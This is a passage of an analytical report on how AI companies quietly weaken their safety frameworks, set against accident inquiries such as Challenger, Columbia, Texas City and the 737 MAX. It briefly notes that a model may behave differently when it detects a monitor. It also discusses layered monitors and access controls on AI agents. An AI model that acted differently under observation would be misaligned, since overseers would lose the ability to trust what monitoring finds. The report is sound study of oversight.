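| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | No account | No account |

Some of the unannounced changes are important. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version omits both the figure and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling research and access by outsiders and governments. Its new version keeps only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

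In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained why at length. But according to Zhu, Anthropic did not identify 27 other changes in that explanation, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Public debate about the dropped promise may have made the smaller changes easier to miss.

Across all 12 revisions, companies substantively changed or removed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases (75 percent), they weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened even if it also became stronger in another respect. Without these mixed cases, the figure is still 70 percent.

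The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only 48 percent of all changes. Counting changes can't show whether a framework has become weaker overall, because losing one promise to halt a dangerous model could matter more than gaining ten promises to hold meetings. But the 75 percent figure is a fair guide to existing commitments, so someone who relies on one can expect that, if it changes, it will probably get weaker.

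Critics could find every change by comparing the two versions. Software can mark the differences in seconds, but someone then has to work out which ones matter. Anthropic has published a marked-up version for five of its seven revisions, though not for its largest. Zhu checked one of these mark-ups in full and found that it showed all five changes that mattered, while Anthropic's written summaries did not make two of them clear. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies had replaced a file without changing the version number, including two where the change was material. In any of the nine, a critic might not realise that there were two versions to compare.

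### How far can we trust the figures?

The main weakness of Zhu's study is that Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments. A Claude model coded them first, with Zhu's written rules as its only instructions. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 decisions one by one and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Later checks, which also used Claude models, show that the models apply the rules in similar ways, but they could all make the same mistakes. Zhu also both wrote the rules and settled the disputes.

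The hardest judgement was whether a company had announced a change fully or partly. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on announcements was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But their strict rates for this sample were 52 and 55 percent, against Zhu's 58 percent, so the overall result didn't depend much on which of the three did the coding.

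The lenient rate is less stable. After the first review, further checks moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. On its own, this would cut the lenient rate by about 21 percentage points and leave the strict rate unchanged. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu treated each section of a framework as one unit, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

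Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the companies in the study. Its results are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a second team of human coders would be more reassuring. The study also doesn't compare AI companies with other industries, and the rate for banks' or airlines' policies could be just as high as 64 percent.

### Is this decoupling?

Some critics see decoupling in companies' red teaming, and it may also explain the pattern in Zhu's figures. A company that wants its framework to reassure outsiders has a reason to publicise new promises and stay quiet about the ones it drops. Zhu contrasts this with structural secrecy, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People in a large organisation specialise, so nobody sees every change, and whoever writes the changelog leaves out the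 ones they don't know about. Structural secrecy would leave many changes unannounced, but it wouldn't explain why changelogs omit bad news more often than good news.

Zhu found that, on the strict standard, companies failed to announce 70 percent of weakenings fully, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu concludes that this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, but doesn't claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. The people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

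The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it first looks. If companies had announced weakenings as often as strengthenings, 33 more of the 252 changes, or 13 percent, would have been clear to readers. Most of the silence is unrelated to whether a change was a weakening or a strengthening. Companies did not fully announce 62 percent of their new commitments, although these were usually good news, and a company carefully managing its image would probably have announced more of them. Structural secrecy or ordinary haste therefore seems to explain most of the pattern, and a bias towards announcing good news seems to explain a smaller part.

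Zhu also compares a policy with the company's description of it, whereas decoupling is a gap between a policy and what the company does. Weakening a policy can reduce decoupling. If a company promises outside tests before every release, stops arranging them and later deletes the promise, its policy matches its behaviour again. Williams and Freund made a similar point when they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. But if a company deletes a promise quietly, customers and critics may think it still applies.

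A proper test for decoupling would check whether companies do what their frameworks require. The evidence in earlier sections is mixed. OpenAI reportedly gave its superalignment team far less computing power than promised, while Anthropic missed an evaluation deadline by only three days and disclosed the delay. California and the European Union now require companies to explain changes to their frameworks, but a company could do this and still ignore its framework in practice.

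### The view of someone who wrote the reports

David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team who resigned in October 2026, led the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

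In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that he might have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces the passage). If he is right, writing a dozen reports didn't give them the time to reflect that was hoped for in the 2019 proposal. His remark is only about big changes, so the reports may still have led to smaller improvements, such as an extra test or a better filter.

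Robinson also criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which get larger as models become more capable. Under this approach, a system card mainly helps with the next launch, because many problems appear after staff have written it. He also called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". If he is right, even a careful author with plenty of time could describe the most important risk only vaguely.

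We should treat Robinson's testimony with some caution. He had left the company and hired a public relations firm, although he wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Some online commenters argued that people who resign from AI companies on principle should disclose how many shares they hold. Robinson had also led the work he criticised, so he knew it well but had a reason to blame its shortcomings on the company's pace. But Constantin reports that he described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, which doesn't sound like an attempt at revenge.

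OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and the company had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. He promised better real-time monitoring and training that teaches models to act responsibly, as well as the security and testing work mentioned earlier. These changes address the failures Robinson described, but not his complaint that staff had too little time between launches to consider anything larger. OpenAI published its next system card, for GPT-6.2 Astra, a little over six weeks after Robinson resigned.

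## What have accident inquiries in other industries found about production pressure?

Most of what outsiders know about pressure inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves, anonymous staff or former staff. Investigators of older accidents usually had better access, because they could question the people who made the decisions and read memos that engineers wrote before the accidents. Four of the best-documented inquiries examined two space shuttle accidents, a refinery explosion and a pair of airliner crashes. All four found production pressure, which is pressure from deadlines, budgets, rivals or owners to deliver sooner or more cheaply.

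### Challenger: an objection without a number

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold and fills gaps more slowly.

NASA had promised more shuttle flights than it could manage, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). It projected 24 flights a year by 1990, but the nine it flew in 1985 already strained its staff and supplies. Some employees worked 72 hours a week, and technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts for Challenger from other shuttles.

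Engineers had known about problems with the joint since 1977, when a test showed that it opened under pressure when it should have closed. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in 1981, and from the tenth mission onwards more than half of the flights had such damage. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal warning about a problem serious enough to justify not launching, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. Also that July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill the crew.

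The evening before the launch, forecasters expected a launch temperature of about 26°F (–3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and that flight had left the most soot behind the seal. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it shouldn't launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled", but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

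Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again and gave up when nobody seemed to listen. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers then recommended launching. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument.

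Mulloy's remark about April shows why the objection was so unwelcome. Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, which would have been a short delay. But a 53°F rule would have applied to every later launch in cold weather, so accepting the engineers' argument could have set NASA's schedule back by far more than a day.

Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he couldn't. NASA had also asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he didn't have the data to do it.

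Better numbers were available. The managers looked at the seven flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. They left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission put them back in:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

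If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would have damage was about 1 in 300. The Rogers Commission drew its dividing line after the accident, when it knew what to look for, so this figure somewhat overstates how obvious the pattern was. Still, anyone with the flight records could have made the table in an hour. Finding such trends was the job of NASA's safety staff, who were not invited to the teleconference. The Commission also found that the chief engineer's office, which oversaw safety for the whole agency, had one person who spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another who spent a tenth.

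The nearest parallel at an AI company is a red teamer who objects to a launch. OpenAI's staff testers were in a similar position in April 2025, when they felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off but had no measurement to counter the good test results. The parallel is loose, because Boisjoly had helped investigate a part that his own company made and could point to photographs of soot, whereas the testers couldn't name the fault. The stakes also differed, because a rocket launch can't be reversed, while OpenAI began withdrawing its update within days.

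### Columbia: the pictures nobody took

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and broke a hole in the front edge of the left wing. NASA (2011) estimates that the foam was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the wing through the hole and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

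The shuttle's external tank wasn't supposed to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that it lost foam on 65 of the 79 flights for which pictures were available. Engineers considered this dangerous at first. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights and called it "in-family", meaning a problem that staff had seen before and believed they understood.

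In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a part of the space shuttle's external tank that had shed foam before, and damaged a booster. NASA had declared an "In-Flight Anomaly" after the earlier losses it knew of, which had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers assigned an "action" instead, and let its deadline slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

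NASA's safety office reassured managers with a calculation that foam had a 99 percent chance of staying on during each flight. The calculation included the matching part on the right of the tank, which had never shed foam, and left out several earlier losses on the left. After the accident, the Board found seven losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA was planning ten launches in under 16 months. The chance of at least one more loss during those launches was 65 percent at the Board's rate, compared with 10 percent at the safety office's rate.

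Those ten launches were meant to finish the main American section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing the support of the White House and Congress. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left, and managers privately expected to miss the date by a month or two even with staff working through the holidays. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many employees disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported the employees.

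The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the shuttle. They couldn't see the damage, partly because one camera was out of focus, which the Board blamed on years of cuts to the camera teams. The engineers therefore made the first of three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers turned them all down. The engineers had to rely instead on a computer model that NASA had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, although the piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches.

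Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's final mission, mostly asked what the foam strike would mean for the next launch. She reread the argument that had cleared the shuttle to fly after an earlier foam strike in October and emailed a colleague, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She had attended the meeting that accepted that argument and hadn't questioned it.

Furniss reported in Flight International that Hal Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had kept the agency from accepting an offer of satellite images. Gehman also said nobody knew whether the images would have saved the crew. The Board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have succeeded. Managers had assumed during the flight that nothing could be done, which made the images seem less valuable. People have little reason to pay for monitoring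 if they think they can't act on what it finds.

NASA had acted differently in December 1988, when debris hit the shuttle Atlantis and mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on board in 2003, so the comparison isn't exact. Atlantis was also flying only the second mission after the Challenger accident, when people were probably at their most careful.

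For AI companies, this case is mainly a warning about how staff classify what monitoring finds. Once NASA classed foam loss as an "action" instead of an "anomaly", it no longer had to deal with the problem before the next flight. Similarly, Anthropic's reviewers marked real warnings as false positives, which let faulty training environments stay in use. But NASA had only 113 flights to study, with usable pictures of most of them, whereas an AI company has to choose which of millions of sessions to look at. Unlike foam, a model may also behave differently when it detects a monitor.

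### Texas City: fewer injuries, more danger

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess flowed into a vent drum open to the air, sprayed out of the top and exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. All the dead were in or near trailers, some just 121 feet from the drum, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated.

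Shortly after BP acquired the Texas City refinery in its merger with Amoco, BP's chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at its refineries, although much of the equipment at Texas City was already in disrepair. In late 2004, executives challenged the refinery to cut another 25 percent. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* adds that the cuts reduced the number of operators and the training budget, and that attempts to replace the 1950s vent drum had failed because of the cost.

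Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* quotes an internal BP report from 2002, before the disaster, that described the refinery's problems as "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". A study the next year found that managers usually cut improvements to reliability, and outside auditors called the plant's condition poor. In 2004 the refinery had three major accidents, in which three people died.

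The warnings at BP reached senior executives, whereas those at NASA had stopped partway up the organisation. Carolyn Merritt, the Safety Board's chair, says in EHS Today's *CSB* that executives in London, including at least one member of BP's executive board, saw these audits and studies. BP spent some more money, but Merritt thought it was too little, too late and not aimed at the main problems.

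One reason was that executives measured safety by the injury rate, which BP had cut by 70 percent at Texas City. But most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and burns, and a refinery can prevent many of them without inspecting its pipes. The Safety Board's full report of 2007 found that half of the refinery's bonus formula was based on cost and a tenth on safety, which was measured by the injury rate. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, BP rewarded the part of safety that it could measure. The American workplace regulator made a similar mistake. CBS News reported that it concentrated its inspections on plants with high injury rates, and so gave less attention to rare catastrophes.

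BP disputed that budgets were to blame. A spokesman said its own investigation hadn't identified earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or immediate cause (Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*). This is compatible with the Safety Board's conclusion if BP's investigation covered why the tower overflowed that day and the Board's covered why the instruments were unreliable and the operators exhausted. BP also had a point that money wouldn't have fixed everything, since operators had often run the tower too full during earlier start-ups and managers could have stopped this cheaply.

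An AI company could repeat the mistake about injury rates by judging its monitoring by the number of accounts it blocks. That figure could improve every month while the company's own AI agents gained access to more systems with little monitoring. The comparison is weaker for physical decay, because a refinery's pipes corrode over decades, whereas a developer replaces its models every few months. Neglect at a developer is more likely to build up in its testing tools, access controls and staff.

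### The 737 MAX: what the manual left out

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered a function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The most detailed account of the commercial pressure is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House transportation committee.

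Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after its rival Airbus had begun taking large orders for a more efficient version of the A320. Boeing decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new plane, and promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need training in a simulator. If they did need it, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million for each plane, and Southwest's first order was for 150.

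This promise gave Boeing a reason to say little about MCAS. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that employees worried regulators might require more certification work and training if they emphasised MCAS as a new function. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An employee whom Boeing had authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed to this.

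The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees because it has too few experts to check everything itself. These employees still work for the manufacturer and report to its managers. In a 2016 survey of these employees at Boeing, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it.

In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. It later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who set training requirements agreed without knowing about the more powerful version.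 Prosecutors charged the chief technical pilot with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Of the four accidents, this one bears most directly on model documentation. A developer that has promised customers a smooth upgrade has a reason to describe a new ability as a small change to an old one, especially if calling it new would trigger more tests. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. There is no evidence that the omission hid a danger, and OpenAI didn't need a regulator's approval. Hardly anyone reads a system card in an emergency, also unlike a flight manual, which a pilot needs in order to act within seconds.

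Better documentation might not have been enough. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The Ethiopian pilots carried out part of the procedure and still couldn't regain control.

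### Did managers gamble, or stop seeing the danger?

A simple explanation of these accidents is that managers knowingly took risks to meet a deadline or save money. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre that managed the boosters, the Rogers Commission believed that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette because each time the shuttle survived, NASA thought it could lower its standards a little further.

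In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which was not what she had expected when she began studying the accident. She called the problem the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard because nothing has yet gone wrong.

Engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage, formally recognised it as a risk, analysed it, concluded that it was acceptable and flew again. The next time they saw similar damage, it was no longer unexpected. For example, the original design of this joint allowed no burning of the O-rings. NASA calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. This seemed to leave a thin margin, and a later test raised the limit to 0.125 inches.

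Vaughan also points out that launching would have been a terrible gamble for a manager who understood the danger. Waiting a day would have been embarrassing, but losing a shuttle would kill seven people, end careers and ground the fleet. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol makes more sense if he thought the launch was safe but respected the contractor's judgement. Mulloy told the Commission that he had informed "everyone" about the O-rings, which one would not expect from somebody trying to hide the problem.

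The records also contain evidence against Vaughan's account. The briefings got shorter and milder as they moved up the hierarchy. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature became a single page that omitted it. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." And on the evening before the launch, several engineers plainly still saw the danger. Vaughan answers that NASA's culture required numerical evidence, so a worry without it counted as a weak argument, even to some of the people who shared the worry.

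The two official inquiries into the Challenger accident also disagreed. The Rogers Commission stressed that information hadn't reached NASA's top managers, although it found that headquarters received a briefing in August 1985 detailed enough to require action before the next flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought communication was not the underlying problem, and blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people who already had enough information to act. It also thought the drive for 24 flights a year had contributed to unsafe launches.

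Vaughan's theory seems to fit Columbia better, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board used her term for the history of foam loss. The Board's use of the term is weaker support for the theory because Vaughan worked with the Board and helped write part of its report. The theory fits Texas City less well, because BP's auditors never came to regard the plant as normal, and told executives so. Some Boeing employees did make a calculated choice, but they were trying to avoid a training requirement and may well have thought the plane was safe. People at a company can therefore carry out a small deception deliberately without realising that they are putting lives at risk.

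### Drift under cost pressure

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can bear; and if it crosses the third, it has an accident. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and employees push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both move the organisation towards the third boundary, which, unlike the limits on money and workload, is usually invisible until somebody crosses it. Rasmussen therefore thought it was a mistake to look for one bad decision behind an accident.

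Several layers of protection make the third boundary harder to see. To use invented figures, suppose that an AI company relies on training, a monitor and access controls to stop harmful actions by its agents, that each fails independently in 1 case in 100, and that 10,000 dangerous situations arise each year. All three will fail together about once a century. Now suppose that each team cuts spending on its safeguard, unaware that the others are doing the same, and that each safeguard then fails in 1 case in 20. The company can expect 1.25 accidents a year, 125 times as many as before. If only one team had made the cut, the company could have expected an accident only about once every 20 years, and the team could reasonably have said that the cut did no harm.

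Rasmussen's theory predicts that dismissing the person who made the last mistake will achieve little, because the next person will face the same pressures. It also predicts that the effects of a safety campaign will wear off unless those pressures change. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible, so that people could tell how close they were to it.

The many separate cuts to maintenance, training and staff at Texas City fit Rasmussen's theory well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board similarly described small pieces of risk adding up until managers no longer knew the total. The theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure an organisation's distance from the boundary before an accident, and after one it is easy to say that the organisation must have drifted. It also needs qualifying, because customers, courts and regulators can push an organisation away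 from the boundary, as OpenAI's spending on security after the Hugging Face intrusion suggests.

### Can careful organisations avoid accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that some organisations could stay on the safe side, which Rasmussen had implied was possible. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, classifies technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. Parts of a complex system affect each other in ways that nobody expects, and tight coupling means that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it, and that adding safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity.

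Something similar happened at Anthropic, where a single setting disabled both the filters on contractors' conversations and the means of noticing that the filters were off. But Perrow's theory doesn't explain the four accidents in this section very well. He didn't count Challenger as a normal accident, because people had warned about the part that failed. In all four cases, someone had identified the main hazard beforehand.

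Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin instead studied organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than expected for such hazardous work. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant, where they found constant training, spare people and equipment, and rewards for admitting mistakes. During busy periods on a carrier, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, even if that person had a low rank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on this work when it listed the traits of institutions that put reliability before economic efficiency.

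Telling Lund to put on his management hat before the Challenger launch was almost the reverse of the practice on a well-run aircraft carrier, where Boisjoly could probably have stopped the launch himself. But the Berkeley researchers mostly studied organisations that had no rivals for customers and whose equipment changed slowly. AI companies compete for customers and their technology changes quickly, so they might copy the carrier's habits but lack the money or time to keep them up.

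The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the evidence to favour the reliability researchers, because no weapon had detonated by accident. Instead he found a series of close calls, some caused by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained more. A defender of reliability theory can reply that every close call ended safely. An organisation may have avoided disaster through skill or luck, and a few decades may be too short to tell which.

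The theories differ more usefully in what they predict for a future accident at an AI company:

| Theory | What investigators would find | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | Minutes in which staff openly reviewed a fault and accepted slightly more of it each time | Outsiders who compare current practice with the original standard |
| Knowing gamble | Warnings that managers understood and kept to themselves | Penalties for those managers and protection for whoever reports them |
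| Rasmussen's drift | Small savings by many teams, none alarming alone | Regular measurements of how much protection is left |
| Normal accidents | A strange combination of minor faults, even at a company with a generous safety budget | A simpler system, or more time to step in |
| High-reliability research | Too little training and spare capacity, and staff who hid mistakes | The habits of more careful organisations |

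More than one row could be right. Investigators might find that engineers had normalised a fault while an executive knowingly ignored it.

### Inquiries study only disasters

Governments hold large inquiries after disasters, but seldom after rushed projects that turn out well. This is a serious weakness in all this evidence, because we can't see how much pressure matters without the successful projects for comparison. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, and so couldn't see that cold mattered.

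Finding heavy production pressure in all four inquiries should make us only modestly more confident that pressure is dangerous, because most large projects may be under heavy pressure. If 80 percent are, and pressure has no effect on safety, four inquiries into randomly chosen disasters would still all find heavy pressure 41 percent of the time. If pressure instead tripled the risk of disaster, they would all find it 73 percent of the time. These four accidents are also far from a random sample, because people who write about production pressure choose them partly for how clearly they illustrate it.

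Successes under pressure are easy to find. The Apollo programme met its deadline of landing people on the Moon before the end of the 1960s, though a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967. The Rogers Commission nevertheless held up Apollo's thorough procedures as the standard that the shuttle programme had abandoned. The last shuttle flight before Columbia's fatal mission was under the same schedule, had the same unresolved foam problem and landed safely.

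Investigators also know the outcome, which can make warnings look clearer than they were, and an accident gives them a reason to search for pressure, which nobody does after a success. A statistical study that includes uneventful projects can avoid some of these problems, but inquiries are better at showing how pressure affects a decision. Lund's account of having to prove that the motor would fail is good evidence that this can happen to a capable engineer, though not of how often it happens.

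Of these cases, BP's comes closest to allowing an internal comparison. The chief executive's 25 percent cut applied to all the company's refineries, and after the Texas City explosion an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker examined the five in the United States. The panel found serious weaknesses at all five in how BP managed process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases), though only Texas City had blown up.

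## Do statistical studies confirm that pressure makes work less safe?

Most statistical studies find that pressure makes work less safe, although the effects are usually modest. Unlike the accident inquiries, these studies compare large numbers of firms, drugs or airlines, including the many where nothing went wrong. In three of the main studies, pressure was associated with differences of about 7 to 20 percent in accidents, injuries or side effects. An important exception is that safety did not get worse when profit-seeking companies bought about half of America's nuclear reactors.

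### Firms that only just meet a profit forecast

Financial analysts forecast the quarterly profits of large American companies, and investors may sell their shares in a company that falls even slightly short. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after the company missed one forecast by a penny, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who is two cents a share short might close the gap by postponing safety training or asking for overtime. Those measures probably wouldn't close a 20-cent gap, and a manager who is 20 cents ahead doesn't need them.

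Using this reasoning, Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, treated firms that had met the forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share as having been under pressure, and compared their injury records with those of other firms. The records covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, with a separate figure for each factory or distribution centre. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at firms that had just met the forecast and 3.69 at the others. After adjusting for other differences between the firms, Caskey and Ozel estimated that injury rates were between 5 and 15 percent higher at the firms under pressure, and they summarise the difference as roughly 12 percent.

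Among the firms that had just met the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. They were also higher where each employee produced more. But 10 percent more output per employee went with only about 1 percent more injuries, so faster work alone probably explains little of the gap.

The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel inferred that a firm was under pressure from the fact that it narrowly met its forecast. A busy quarter, with new staff and long shifts, could have led to both the narrow success and the injuries without any pressure from investors. But this doesn't easily explain why firms that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries, since they were presumably at least as busy. It also doesn't explain why the gap in injuries was smaller where injuries cost the firm more, which was the case in highly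 unionised industries, in states where injuries pushed up insurance costs, and at firms that relied on government contracts, which they could lose through a poor safety record.

Later researchers have found similar patterns. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies under attack from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. In a 2022 study, American firms released 15 percent more toxic material in quarters when they were close to their forecasts than in quarters when they were far above or below them. This extends the pattern beyond workers, because pollution mostly harms people outside the firm. Workplaces also became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. The new owners no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, but they also wanted a clean record to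 show the next buyer, so the improvement may have had little to do with relief from pressure.

These studies are better evidence about ordinary injuries than about disasters. The risk of a disaster can rise while injuries fall, as happened at Texas City.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approval deadlines are a closer comparison to an AI company's safety team, because they put pressure on the people who check the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits on its reviews of new drugs until 1992. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, but in return required it to decide on nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for urgent drugs and 12 months for the rest, and Congress cut the 12-month limit to ten months in 1997. If the FDA was late too often, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

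Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed this the same year with evidence that the result wasn't robust, and a 2017 study also cast doubt on it. Two of the officials helped write the 2017 study, so the two challenges aren't fully independent.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data from a longer period to re-examine the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first confirmed that the deadlines had changed the FDA's timing. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, whereas before 1992 unusually few approvals had come in the sixth month. They then followed 337 drugs after approval and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline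 with those approved at any other time.

Compared with the other drugs, the deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious safety warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. If 2 percent of the other drugs were withdrawn (an invented figure), the second ratio would mean that about 12 percent of the deadline drugs were. But safety withdrawals are rare, so the 6.92 figure must depend on a handful of drugs and could easily be much too high.

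Another explanation is that drugs whose reviews last until the deadline are harder to judge. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's urgency and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. Their comparison group also included drugs that had missed the deadline, which are presumably the hardest cases. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs whose reviews had taken about as long before the deadlines existed, and got similar results. These checks make the explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because the researchers couldn't observe everything that made a drug hard to judge.

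A newer study avoids part of this dispute by looking at informal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined thousands of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. Regulators issued 18.6 percent of them in December, more than twice the average for other months, although no country in the study formally judged its regulator on output by the end of the calendar year. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States or Europe. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

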